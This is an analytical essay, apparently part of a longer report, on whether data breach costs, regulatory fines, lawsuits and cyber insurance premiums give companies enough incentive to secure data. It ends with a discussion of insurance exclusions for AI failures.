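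Customers may also gain little by leaving. Switching doesn't recover their stolen data, and the next company may be no safer. Investors seem to suspect this too, since Kamiya and colleagues found that rivals' shares also fall after an attack. A customer who believes that every bank will eventually be breached has no reason to prefer one that hasn't been breached yet.

Victims also often can't tell which company to blame, so they don't know which one to stop buying from. If a thief opens a credit card in someone's name two years after a breach, the Social Security number could have come from any of several leaked files.

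Finally, people get tired of notices. *Fear trumps anger when it comes to data breaches*, an article by researchers in The Conversation, reports that a third of customers returned after a breach without changing their passwords, and more than half returned after making some changes. It suggests "privacy fatigue", the belief that trying to keep data secure is futile, as a likely explanation. *Individuals Reactions to Data Breaches*, a survey that gathered 792 responses about 189 breaches, also found some fatigue, but for more than half of the breaches, participants said they had changed their passwords or were very likely to.

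Customers can leave a company after a data breach, but for most kinds of data few stay away for long. This weakens the incentive for companies to avoid harming those they do business with.

### The bill for a typical breach

A company also has to pay for investigators, lawyers, letters to victims and credit monitoring. The best-known estimate of these costs comes from a 2016 study by Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at the think tank RAND. The study covered about 12,000 incidents from a database that the company Advisen compiles for insurers. Only 921 had any cost data, and 602 of those were data breaches. The mean cost of a breach was $5.87m, but the median was $170,000.

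A few disasters explain the gap between the mean and the median. The 602 breaches cost about $3.5bn in total, and the most expensive one cost $572m, 16% of the total. CISA prefers the median as a description of an ordinary incident. The mean is more relevant to incentives, because a company deciding how much to spend on security has to allow for rare disasters too. With a 5% yearly chance of a breach, the expected loss is about $290,000 a year using the mean and $8,500 using the median.

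Both numbers are uncertain because more than 90% of the incidents had no cost data. Expensive breaches get more press coverage and more lawsuits, so their costs are more likely to be known, which makes the typical breach look more expensive than it is. But the figures usually leave out lost sales and damage to reputation.

Romanosky's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (RAND, 2016) reports that most incidents cost companies less than 0.4% of annual revenue, while fraud costs them 5% on average. The real gap is wider, because companies lose money to fraud every year and most don't have a costly breach every year. Romanosky concluded that companies lack a strong incentive to invest more in security, but also that "maybe the firms are already doing the right thing". In *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think* (2016), the security expert Bruce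 Schneier agreed that the cost to companies is low, but argued that this is a sign of market failure because the cost leaves out the harm to other people.

Most of the largest breaches cost companies little relative to their revenue. CISA added up the published costs of 12 of the largest incidents, and nine came to less than 1% of the company's annual revenue. The health insurer Anthem spent $375.5m, or 0.48% of its revenue, after a breach affecting 78.8 million people. The exceptions were Equifax at 4.9%, Yahoo's 2014 breach at 7.6%, and Ashley Madison, a site for people seeking affairs, at 11.7%. These totals are partial, and legal costs can continue for years.

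CISA also found only a weak link between the cost of a large breach and the number of people affected. Anthem's costs were almost $5 per person. Sony Pictures spent $43m after an attack that affected 47,000 people, or about $900 each. Yahoo's 2013 breach affected a billion accounts and cost $16m, or less than two cents each. If exposing twice as many people adds little to the cost of a breach, a company saves little by deleting records it no longer needs.

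Costs appear to have risen since Romanosky's study. Cyentia's *IRIS 2025* estimates that the median loss from a security incident grew 15-fold, from $190,000 in 2008 to almost $3m in 2024. But Cyentia's 2020 report found a median of $196,000 for 2009 to 2019. Either most of the increase came after 2019, or the newer records include more of the large incidents. A $3m loss is still only 0.015% of revenue for a company with $20bn in sales.

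### Why published averages disagree

The cost figure that appears most often in the news comes from a yearly survey that the Ponemon Institute conducts and IBM sponsors. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the global average cost of a breach at a record $4.99m, up 12% in a year. The survey covered 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026.

This looks similar to Romanosky's mean of $5.87m, but the two averages measure different things. CISA's review makes it possible to compare several sources:

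| Source | Cases | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanosky, data breaches | 602 | $5.87m | $170,000 |
| NetDiligence insurance claims, smaller firms | 2,003 | $178,000 | $48,000 |
| NetDiligence insurance claims, large firms | 78 | $5.55m | $1m |
| Ponemon, US companies, 2017 | 63 | $7.35m | not given |
| Ponemon, same companies, without lost business | 63 | $3.32m | not given |

More than half of Ponemon's US average in 2017 was lost business, meaning customers who left and the cost of replacing them, which Romanosky's figures mostly exclude. Ponemon also left out breaches of more than 100,000 records that year, while Romanosky's mean depends heavily on these breaches. If both had counted the same costs for the same kinds of breach, their averages would have been much further apart.

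The methods differ as well. Ponemon interviews staff at companies that agree to take part, asks them to estimate the costs, and then applies its own unpublished method. It warned in 2017 that its sampling did not support margins of error. Its estimates of lost business are particularly doubtful given how quickly customers returned in the studies above. An employee interviewed a few months after a breach may have seen sales fall but not yet recover.

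Insurance claims show that a $5m breach is unusual for most companies. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), which covers claims from 2020 to 2024, only 0.7% of claims from companies with revenue under $2bn reached $5m, compared with 24% of claims from larger companies. Claims leave out losses that the policy doesn't cover, and Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) notes that open claims also include amounts that insurers have set aside but not yet paid. Still, IBM's average is a poor guide to what a small or medium-sized company should expect.

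### When a company's own operations stop

In IBM's survey, "lost business" includes both customers who leave in anger and sales that a company loses because it can't operate, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million* (2026). The two losses create different incentives. A company can keep trading after a thief copies its customer file, because the original is still in place, but it loses income immediately if an attacker locks its computers.

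NetDiligence's claims from 2014 to 2018, which CISA also reviewed, suggest that stopped operations are the more expensive problem for the company. Among smaller firms that claimed for lost income, the median loss was $45,000, compared with median costs of $8,000 for notifying victims and $5,000 for credit monitoring. The largest claim in the sample was $80m for a network outage, and the largest for hacking was $64m.

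The difference is less clear in a typical case. For smaller firms, system glitches cost an average of $1.9m and hacking $337,000, but the medians were almost the same, at $79,000 and $74,000. There were only ten glitches, and one that cost $17.5m raised their average. Among the famous cases, the drug maker Merck lost $310m in 2017, less than Anthem did, in an incident for which CISA lists no stolen records. So interruption doesn't always cost more, though it can cause very large losses without exposing anyone's data.

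Maréchal and colleagues, however, found that share prices fell after data breaches but found no significant effect from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Ransomware may have become more serious since many of those attacks took place. Cyentia found that ransomware costs had risen sharply by 2024, while the largest system intrusions cost far less than they used to.

A company probably bears a larger share of the total harm when an incident stops its operations than when data is stolen, even if both incidents cost it the same amount. When operations stop, customers and suppliers suffer too, but the company itself loses the sales. After a data theft, much of the harm falls on the people whose data was stolen. A company that considers only its own losses should therefore be more willing to pay for backups that restore its operations than for measures that protect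 other people's data.

The law firm Baker Hostetler reported that in 73% of its ransom cases, victims restored their files from backups or otherwise managed without paying. Some gangs have adapted by stealing the data before locking it and threatening to publish it. IBM (2026) found that ransomware attackers most often threatened the company's reputation (41% of cases), ahead of threatening to expose employee data or intellectual property. These threats work only on companies that expect publication to hurt them. The penalty for exposing data may be small on average, but some companies fear it enough to pay criminals to avoid it.

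## Fines and lawsuits after a data breach

Regulators and courts can make a company pay for a breach even if its customers stay. Before 2018 the sums were usually trivial for a large company. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), could then fine a company at most £500,000. In 2020 it fined British Airways £20m, and in June 2026 South Korea's regulator fined the online retailer Coupang 423.6bn won ($278m) for a breach. Both companies are large, and the first premise depends on the size of the fine relative to the size of the company.

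### How a regulator sets a breach fine

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, sets two ceilings on fines. If a company fails to secure data or to report a breach on time, a regulator can fine it up to €10m or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If it breaks one of the regulation's basic principles, for example by using personal data without a legal basis, the ceiling is €20m or 4%, again whichever is higher.

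Fines for security failures can exceed the lower ceiling, because keeping data secure is also one of the GDPR's basic principles. The law firm Hunton notes that the ICO found British Airways in breach of both the principle, in Article 5(1)(f), and the ordinary security duty, in Article 32. Breaching the principle exposed the airline to the 4% ceiling.

Regulators have a lot of discretion in setting fines below the legal maximum. The GDPR requires them to consider how serious the failure was and how long it lasted, how many people it affected and how badly, how sensitive the data was, and whether the company was negligent or had offended before. Cooperating with the investigation and helping the victims lower the fine. None of these factors requires the regulator to estimate the total harm and charge the company for it.

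South Korea's method is closer to a formula. The maximum fine is 0.9% to 3% of the company's average revenue over three years, depending on the severity of the offence and excluding unrelated revenue (Lee, 2026, *Coupang's record privacy fine sparks proportionality debate, investment concerns*). The Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Fined Record 624.9 Billion Won* puts Coupang's average revenue at about 32tn won, so the fine could have reached 960bn won. The regulator left out revenue from food delivery and video streaming. It counted Coupang's careless handling of its login system against the company, but gave it credit for a clean record, cooperating and compensating users. The breach fine came to 44% of the maximum. The credit for cooperation is odd, since Lee reports that the regulator also planned a criminal complaint accusing Coupang of deleting access logs.

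### From the proposed fine to the final one

The first fine a regulator announces can be several times what the company ends up paying. In July 2019 the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said it intended to fine British Airways £183.39m, about 1.5% of the airline's annual revenue. Fifteen months later it announced a fine of £20m (ICO, 2020) over an attack the airline had not noticed for more than two months. That is 0.16% of the airline's revenue, which *British Airways fined £20m over data breach* (Simmons & Simmons, 2020) puts at £12.26bn. The law firm Harbottle & Lewis puts the number of people affected at 429,612, so the fine was about £47 per person.

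The ICO cut its proposed fine for British Airways from about £183m to £20m. The pandemic had devastated airlines by then, but it accounts for only £4m of the reduction. In its penalty notice, the ICO started from £30m, took off 20% for the airline's efforts to limit the damage, and then took off the £4m for the pandemic. Most of the cut, about £153m, came before these adjustments. British Airways had objected to an unpublished ICO document that tied fines to turnover, and the ICO stopped using it.

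Marriott's case was similar. Hackers broke into the reservation system of Starwood, another hotel group, in 2014. Marriott bought Starwood in 2016, and nobody noticed the intrusion until September 2018, by which time it had affected an estimated 339 million guest records (ICO, 2020). The ICO proposed a fine of £99.2m. Its final calculation started at £28m, which it reduced to £22.4m for mitigating factors and then to £18.4m because of the pandemic (Boardman, *Information Commissioner fines Marriott International Inc. £18.4 million*). The ICO could fine Marriott only for the months of the breach after the GDPR took effect.

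About 30 million of the records exposed in the Marriott breach belonged to residents of the European Economic Area, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines. Marriott's fine came to about 61p for each of those records and around 0.1% of its annual revenue.

The ICO has continued to reduce its proposed fines since the pandemic. In 2025 it fined Capita, an outsourcing company, £14m for a breach affecting 6.6 million people, after proposing £45m. Capita had improved its security and agreed to settle. A company that used the proposed fines to decide how much to spend on security would overstate the penalty about ninefold for British Airways, fivefold for Marriott and threefold for Capita.

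### The American route

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, can act against a company whose poor security amounts to an unfair or deceptive practice, but it usually can't fine it for a first offence. It can obtain a consent order, a settlement in which the company agrees to make changes under supervision, often for 20 years. If the company breaks the order, the FTC can seek fines. State attorneys general sue under their states' consumer-protection laws, often together. Victims can also bring class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

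Equifax faced all of these after its 2017 breach. It agreed to pay between $575m and $700m to settle with the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and 50 states and territories (FTC, 2019). Of the minimum, $300m went into a fund for victims, $175m to the states and territories, and $100m to the bureau, which can fine companies for a first offense. Equifax would owe the other $125m only if the fund ran out.

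The minimum payment was about 17% of Equifax's annual revenue. CISA's partial tally put the cost of the whole breach at 4.9% of revenue, less than a third of this payment alone. But the payment comes to only $3.91 for each of the roughly 147 million people affected.

T-Mobile US paid a similar amount per person but a far smaller share of its revenue. After a hacker took data on about 76.6 million people in 2021, the company settled a class action for $350m and promised to spend another $150m on security. In 2024 it settled with the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, over this breach and several later ones. It paid a $15.75m penalty and agreed to spend the same amount on security.

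### Record fines in South Korea

Some of the largest breach fines of 2025 and 2026 came from South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission. In August 2025 it fined SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, 134.8bn won ($97m) after hackers took data on more than 23 million users. The Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion Won* reports that the company had neglected basic measures such as encryption and security updates. SK Telecom has challenged the fine in court.

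Ten months later, the commission fined Coupang three times as much for a breach in which a former employee forged login tokens and reached the data of more than 37 million users. Coupang told American investors that the culprit had saved data from only about 3,000 accounts and then deleted it. If that is true, the commission was mainly punishing Coupang for exposing the data and for its poor security, since criminals had little chance to misuse what the culprit took.

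Coupang has also sued over its fine. The Korea Times' *Court rejects injunction lawsuit by Coupang over data breach-related fine* (2026) reports that a Seoul court refused in November to block the fine, but the final amount still depends on the main case.

The table compares these penalties with each company's annual revenue around the time of the breach or the penalty.

| Company and penalty | Amount | Share of annual revenue | Per person or record |
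|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax, settlement with regulators, 2019 | $575m to $700m | 17% to 21% | $3.91 to $4.76 |
| British Airways, fine, 2020 | £20m | 0.16% | £47 |
| Marriott, fine, 2020 | £18.4m | 0.1% | £0.61 |
| T-Mobile US, class action, 2022 | $350m | 0.4% | $4.57 |
| SK Telecom, fine, 2025 | $97m | 0.75% | $4.17 |
| Capita, fine, 2025 | £14m | 0.6% | £2.12 |
| Coupang, breach fine, 2026 | $278m | 0.9% | $7.51 |
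| KT, fine, 2026 | $37m | 0.2% | $2,250 |

Every company except Equifax paid less than 1% of a year's revenue, even though these are among the best-known cases. The amounts per person varied more, and KT, another Korean mobile operator, is the extreme case. Criminals used unauthorised base stations to enter its network and charged about 240m won to the accounts of 368 customers. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC, 2026) fined KT 53.98bn won, about 225 times the amount stolen.

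In the Korean report *SKT 134.8 billion, KT 54 billion*, An Se-jun (2026) asked the commission to explain the two operators' fines. Its secretary general said that KT's breach was smaller and had not exposed authentication keys, so the commission had rated it "serious" and SK Telecom's "very serious". SK Telecom's breach affected about 1,400 times as many people as KT's, which affected 16,647, but its fine was only about 2.5 times as large. The commission started both calculations from the revenue of a national mobile network.

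A fine based on revenue gives a large company a reason to avoid any breach, but little extra reason to hold data on fewer people. It is also low for small companies with sensitive data. According to Lee, the matchmaking company Duo paid 1.2bn won, about 2,800 won ($2) per member, after hackers obtained the religion, marital history and other details of more than 427,000 members.

### Fines for misusing data

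About a third of Coupang's widely reported 624.7bn won fine was unrelated to the breach. The commission imposed that part, 201.1bn won, because Coupang had collected records of 11.17 million users' online activity without their consent. A different panel of judges suspended it until after the first verdict in Coupang's lawsuit, according to The Korea Times' *Court suspends $147.74 mil. fine imposed on Coupang* (2026).

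The largest privacy fines in Europe are also for what companies chose to do with data, rather than for breaches. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2bn in 2023 for unlawfully sending Europeans' data to the United States, and TikTok €530m in 2025, mostly for sending data to China. It fined Meta less, €251m, for a 2018 breach that exposed 29 million Facebook accounts.

We can learn little from these cases about what companies pay for weak security. A company that uses data unlawfully usually profits from it and can stop whenever it wants, so the fine has to exceed the profit to deter it. A company with weak security saves some money but risks a breach. Meta's €1.2bn fine was nearly five times what the same regulator imposed for a breach, so counting it as a breach penalty would overstate what companies pay for poor security.

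### Why share prices can rise when a fine arrives

In 2019 the FTC imposed a $5bn penalty on Facebook, also for misusing data. The FTC alleged that Facebook had broken a 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over their personal information. It had opened its investigation after news that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of users through an app. The penalty was about 9% of Facebook's revenue for the previous year. Yet when newspapers reported on 12 July that the FTC had approved the settlement, Facebook's shares rose 1.8%, adding about $10bn to the company's value.

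Facebook had told investors in April to expect a fine of $3bn to $5bn. When a fine is announced, the share price reflects only the difference between the fine and what investors expected. For example, if investors think fines of $200m and $600m are equally likely, the share price already includes an expected loss of $400m. A fine of $300m then raises the company's market value by $100m, even though the company pays $300m.

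Coupang's shares rose by 14.1% on the day of its fine. Morgan Stanley had expected a fine of about $400m, while others in the market had feared nearly 1tn won, according to Asianet Newsable. The rise was too large to be explained by relief that the fine was smaller than feared, as such rises often are. At that day's exchange rate, the fine was about $250m less than the feared amount, while the company's market value rose by nearly $4bn. Investors may have worried about worse sanctions than a fine, or the shares may have risen partly for other reasons. The shares were still 40% below their level before the breach, as Hamlin points out in *Coupang's cyber saga may come back to sting*.

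Smaller fines may be more surprising. *The impact of GDPR infringement fines on the market value of firms* (Ford et al., 2023) found an average cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of around -1% up to three days after a fine was announced. The lost market value was almost always far larger than the fine.

A small fine might move a company's share price if it is the first that investors hear of an offence. But comparing the loss in market value with the size of the fine has the same weakness as Kamiya and colleagues' comparison with out-of-pocket costs, because an unrelated fall in a large company's market value can easily be far larger than a small fine.

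### Why victims receive so little

Fines rarely help the people whose data leaked. Downes, writing for the British consumer group Which?, notes that none of British Airways' £20m fine went to its customers. The fine gives the airline the same incentive whoever receives the money, but victims who want compensation generally have to sue.

People who sue over a data breach in American federal courts first need standing, which means showing that they have suffered a concrete injury. The Supreme Court made this harder in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The court allowed only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses to claim damages. It ruled that the risk of TransUnion sending out the other 6,332 people's reports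 was not enough to give them standing to claim damages.

Most victims of a data breach have had their data stolen but may never see it misused. Appeals courts have disagreed about when these victims can sue. In *Tsao v. Captiva MVP* (2021), one court ruled that a restaurant customer who had cancelled his cards before anyone misused them could not sue. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), another let an employee sue after a ransomware gang had published her data.

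Someone who suffers fraud after a data breach has to show which breach led to it. *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti, 2014) found that the odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times higher when people had suffered financial harm, and six times lower when the company had offered free credit monitoring. It also found that defendants settled 30% more often when the victims alleged a financial loss.

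British courts are also strict about proof of harm. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a case about tracking, the UK Supreme Court blocked a claim on behalf of some four million iPhone users because nobody had shown what each had suffered. German courts are more generous. In 2024 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that merely losing control of one's data can justify compensation, and suggested about €100 in a case about data copied from Facebook profiles. If every victim received that much, a breach affecting ten million people would cost €1bn.

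Most victims don't claim the settlement money available to them. The FTC's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), which covered many kinds of consumer settlement, found that 9% of people sent a notice filed a claim in the median case. The average, weighted by the number of notices, was 4%.

When few victims file claims, the company saves money only under some settlements. If it pays only the claims it receives, each victim who doesn't file reduces its bill. If it pays a fixed sum into a fund, its bill stays the same, and the fewer victims file claims, the more each claimant receives. The Equifax settlement offered victims a choice between free credit monitoring and a cash payment of up to $125, but initially set aside only $31m for the cash, enough to pay $125 to 248,000 of the 147 million victims. Within days, so many had applied that the FTC warned them to expect far less.

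### When legal penalties are large

These penalties are arguably no longer small. Before it fined SK Telecom, the Korean commission had never fined a single company more than the 69.2bn won it imposed on Google for collecting data without consent. Coupang's breach fine was six times that. In September 2026 a new law raised the ceiling to 10% of total sales for companies with repeated or very large leaks. If the commission had fined Coupang the same fraction of the new ceiling as it did of the old one, the fine would have been about 1.4tn won.

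California's privacy law has made it easier for victims to sue. If a company's poor security leads to the theft of certain kinds of data, each victim can claim at least $100 without proving a loss. A breach affecting a million Californians therefore creates a potential liability of at least $100m, although companies usually settle for much less.

The size of a fine also doesn't reflect what a regulator's order requires a company to do. In 2024 Marriott agreed to pay $52m to 49 states and the District of Columbia. It also accepted an FTC order that requires a full security programme, outside assessments every two years, and yearly reports to the FTC for 20 years. Facebook paid a $5bn penalty for breaking an FTC order.

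The average share-price loss after a breach is a poor guide to the worst breaches, where legal costs alone can exceed it. Equifax was worth about $17bn before its breach, so an average loss of 1% would have been $170m. It paid at least $575m to settle with regulators and victims, not counting its own lawyers' fees or any insurance payouts. Its market value fell by far more than the settlement.

Finally, revenue can be the wrong basis for judging a fine when a company has thin profit margins. Reuters calculated, in China Daily's *South Korea fines Coupang $409m in country's largest data breach penalty* (2026), that Coupang's two fines together came to 1.4% of its 2025 revenue. Lee (2026), in *Coupang swings to record $798 mil. loss in 1st half*, instead compares them with a year's operating income of about $473m. Coupang also promised users vouchers worth 1.685tn won, four times the breach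 fine. The vouchers cost it less than their face value, because some users never spend them and the rest spend them at Coupang. Even so, Lee reports the company's largest first-half operating loss on record, at a time when Coupang said that customer spending had largely recovered.

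## Whether insurance premiums reward care

Cyber insurance policies commonly pay for investigators, letters to victims, income lost while systems are down, and legal costs. Shifting part of the cost of a breach to an insurer weakens a company's reason to prevent breaches, unless careless clients pay higher premiums than careful ones.

### How insurance could make firms safer

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. As Schwarcz and Wolff recount, officials hoped that insurers would improve computer security as they had improved fire safety, where building owners install sprinklers and smoke detectors to get cover. An insurer sees claims from many companies, so it could learn which protections work. It also renews its policies every year, so it could change its demands much faster than a legislature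 can.

In the earlier example, a company has a 10% yearly chance of a breach that would cost it $100m. A safeguard that halves the chance saves it an average of $5m a year, so it would pay $4m for one. Suppose the company buys full insurance at a premium equal to its expected loss. If the insurer can check that the safeguard is in place, it lowers the premium from $10m to $5m, and the company still gains by buying the safeguard. If the insurer can't check, it charges $10m either way, so the company would save nothing by spending the $4m and goes without. Insurance weakens the incentive to take care when its price doesn't depend on care, which economists call moral hazard.

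Insurers reduce moral hazard by leaving part of each loss with the client. If the client pays the first $20m of the $100m loss, the safeguard saves it $1m a year, which is still too little to justify spending $4m. Policies also limit how much the insurer pays. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) cites typical limits of $10m to $25m, although companies in some industries can stack policies to reach $200m or $300m. Even $300m is about half of what Equifax agreed to pay regulators and victims, so a large company still has a lot to lose from a very bad breach. Moral hazard should be worse at small companies, where one policy can cover the whole loss.

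Insurance can also make things worse for other people. A ransomware victim whose insurer covers the ransom has less reason to refuse to pay, and the money helps the gang attack someone else. In 2021 the insurer AXA said it would stop selling new policies in France that covered ransom payments, after French officials raised concerns.

For premiums to reward care, an insurer needs data on past losses to estimate how much a safeguard reduces them. It also has to verify that clients have the safeguard and keep it working. Finally, its clients' losses must be largely independent, or it may be unable to pay them. Suppose it has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $10m. If the losses are independent, about ten clients claim in a typical year, and the total averages $100m and rarely exceeds $200m. If all 1,000 rely on the same software and fail together, the average is still $100m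 a year, but the insurer owes nothing in most years and $10bn about once a century.

Even an insurer that met all these conditions would pass on only the losses it covers. If the breach in the example does $400m of harm but costs the company $100m, the safeguard is worth $20m a year to society but earns a discount of only $5m. Insurance can't make a company pay for harm it wouldn't otherwise have to pay for. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on the state's plans for AI policy, argues for this reason that insurance probably won't make AI companies bear their costs without liability.

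### How insurers set a cyber premium

Insurers usually keep their pricing private, but many American insurers must file their formulas with state regulators. Romanosky and colleagues examined 235 filings made in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017. They found 69 distinct rate schedules, which are the tables and formulas insurers use to calculate a premium from facts about a client.

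Nineteen of the schedules had flat rates, and most of them made no adjustment for the client, however good its security was. One insurer assumed a 0.20% yearly chance of a computer attack costing $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60. It charged $153, leaving 35% of the premium to cover profit.

The other 50 schedules started from a base rate and adjusted it, in 39 cases partly based on the client's answers to security questions. Using tables that Romanosky and colleagues showed in a presentation of the research, we can work out a sample quote for a health care company worth $200m that wants a $5m limit.

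| Step | Multiply by | Premium so far |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate for a company of $100m to $250m | | $7,000 |
| Limit of $5m instead of $1m | 2.987 | $20,909 |
| Health care | 1.20 | $25,091 |
| Best rating for its security policy | 0.80 | $20,073 |
| *or* worst rating for its security policy | 1.20 | $30,109 |

The formula can reward care. In this example, the company with the best rating pays about $10,000 a year less than the one with the worst. This is only an illustration, because the tables may come from different insurers and a real quote has more steps.

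Company size affects premiums much more than any single security rating does. The base rate rises ninefold, from $5,000 for the smallest companies to $45,000 for the largest, while companies with the worst security rating pay only 1.5 times as much as those with the best. But insurers multiply the factors together, and one Californian formula has separate factors for security infrastructure, governance and payment card controls. If each had the same range as the one in the table, a client rated worst on all three would pay 3.4 times as much as one rated best.

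A bigger problem is that a company could get the best rating, and the discount that comes with it, by maintaining a document. The insurer in the example asks whether the company has a written security policy, reviews it every year and keeps it up to date. Romanosky and colleagues found the same weakness in the 34 questionnaires they studied. Insurers generally asked whether a client had a policy, not what was in it. Few asked much about the client's computer systems, and only one asked how much it spent on security.

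Many of the rates also had little data behind them. One insurer told the regulator that it had received no claims in three years. Another based its loss trend on fiduciary insurance, which covers people who manage things like pension plans. Several copied their competitors. In their presentation, Romanosky and colleagues paraphrased one insurer's explanation as "We're using someone else's guess". A guessed discount of 20% would give clients too little reason to buy a safeguard that halves the risk.

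On paper, insurers penalize companies for past breaches. Almost all the insurers' questionnaires included questions about earlier incidents, and the Californian formula includes a factor for claims history. But the penalty can't be large for a typical client. Average premiums were between $10,000 and $25,000, so doubling the premium after a breach would cost most clients at most an extra $25,000 a year, compared with $170,000 for the median breach in Romanosky's earlier study.

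### Prices since the ransomware surge

Ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, which surprised insurers, and premiums then rose too. US cyber insurance prices more than doubled in the year to the end of 2021, according to the insurance broker Marsh's price index. Schwarcz and Wolff see these increases as evidence of how little insurers knew about predicting or preventing ransomware.

Prices have since fallen for more than three years. Hemenway (2026), in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*, reports that Marsh's index of cyber prices fell by 4% worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, its 13th quarterly fall in a row. In the United States, prices were flat after a run of declines. In Britain, S&P Global put the average cut early in the year at 7%, and at 12% for mid-sized companies. The Marsh index may miss some of these differences because it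 leans towards large clients (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Attacks became more common while insurance prices fell. Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) reports that Marsh's clients had 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May. Marsh attributes many of them to attackers who use AI to find weaknesses. Snape's *Cyber rates keep falling* (2026) suggests that prices may not fall much further because insurers are paying out a growing share of premiums in claims.

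A company that looked only at its own bill could easily draw the wrong lesson about whether insurers reward care. If it earned a 20% discount for better security in a year when prices doubled, it still paid 60% more than the year before. A company that let its security slip in 2025 may well have paid less than it did in 2024.

A company's incentive depends on the gap between what careful and careless clients pay in the same year. When all prices double, a 20% discount is worth twice as many dollars, so years of high premiums gave companies more reason to improve. Insurers could also more easily turn clients away in those years. When prices fall, the discount is worth less, and an insurer that asks hard questions about security risks losing the client to one that doesn't.

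### Did insurers make their clients safer?

Schwarcz and Wolff think cyber insurers mostly failed to reward care through premiums because they lacked reliable information about the risk. Companies didn't have to report most incidents, and attackers changed their methods, so one year's losses were a poor guide to the next year's. Insurers sometimes avoided collecting details of incidents because victims' lawyers might obtain the reports and use them in court.

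Verification was just as difficult. A questionnaire can establish that a company encrypts its data, but not whether it does so well. The company may use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, but have left it off some old accounts. Insurers competing for new clients didn't want to pay for the time and expertise that checking would take, and a $20,000 premium doesn't cover much inspection.

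Losses weren't independent either, because companies everywhere rely on a few operating systems and cloud providers. Insurers responded by limiting how much cover they sold and excluding some disasters, such as attacks by foreign governments. So far the industry has coped. Early estimates of insured losses from a Microsoft outage in November 2026 ranged from $100m to $700m. The higher estimate is about 4% of the $16.6bn in cyber premiums that GlobalData, a research company, expects insurers to collect worldwide this year.

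According to Schwarcz and Wolff, most insurers ended up setting premiums by revenue and industry, which leads clients to think their security makes no difference. Insurers' state filings only partly support this claim, since 39 of the 69 rate schedules did use security questions. But those filings are from 2017 or earlier, and they leave out policies sold outside the state filing system, which many large companies buy. Schwarcz and Wolff's claim that insurers reward what clients write on a form is better supported.

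The usual reply is that insurers changed behaviour by refusing cover. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Insurers need less data to require a safeguard than to set a discount for it, because they only have to believe it is worth having, without knowing whether it cuts losses by 10% or 50%. A requirement also gives clients a much stronger reason to act, since they stand to lose their whole policy rather than a discount.

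Newer insurers, such as Coalition and At-Bay, also scan the parts of a client's systems that are visible from the internet and warn the client about weaknesses. This improves on a yearly questionnaire, although a scan from outside can't show whether backups work or whether staff share passwords. Cloud providers can see more, because they run the systems their customers configure. Woods and Wolff (2024) include partnerships between insurers and cloud providers in their history of the market.

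It is less clear how far these measures have reduced claims. In 2023 Marsh compared its clients' questionnaire answers with their claims. Clients that had hardened their systems, for example by switching off features they didn't need, were more than five times less likely to have had an incident. Clients with multi-factor authentication were only about 1.4 times less likely to have had one, and only if they used it for all remote and administrator logins. If that is right, multi-factor authentication, the best-known of the insurers' demands, was far from the most useful.

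These comparisons can't show that the safeguards caused the difference. A company that hardens its systems probably also trains its staff and installs updates quickly. Coalition reports that its clients make fewer claims than average, but companies that choose an insurer that will scan them may have been more careful to begin with. I would put more weight on a comparison between companies whose insurers required a safeguard and similar companies whose insurers didn't.

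### Insurance for AI failures in 2026

Many companies already have some insurance against AI failures without having asked for it. If a company's chatbot defames someone, for example, a general liability policy may pay because nothing in it excludes AI. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, call this "silent" cover. They think fears about insuring AI are exaggerated, and expect dedicated policies to start small and grow, as cyber insurance did.

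For now, many insurers are trying to end the silent cover. *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reports that standard wording to remove generative AI from general liability policies has been available since January 2026.

It isn't clear how much such exclusions cover. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over them and notes that businesses now use AI for ordinary tasks such as screening job applicants. If a rejected applicant sues for discrimination, the insurer and the employer could disagree about whether the claim is about AI or about hiring. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports a warning from Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

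Exclusions remove moral hazard because a company that has to pay for its own AI failures has more reason to choose a reliable model and check its output. It may also ask the developer to share the risk. Anthropic has promised some customers indemnities (promises to cover their losses) with no upper limit, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. These move the cost to the company that trained the model. However, a small company without insurance may be unable to compensate the people it harms.

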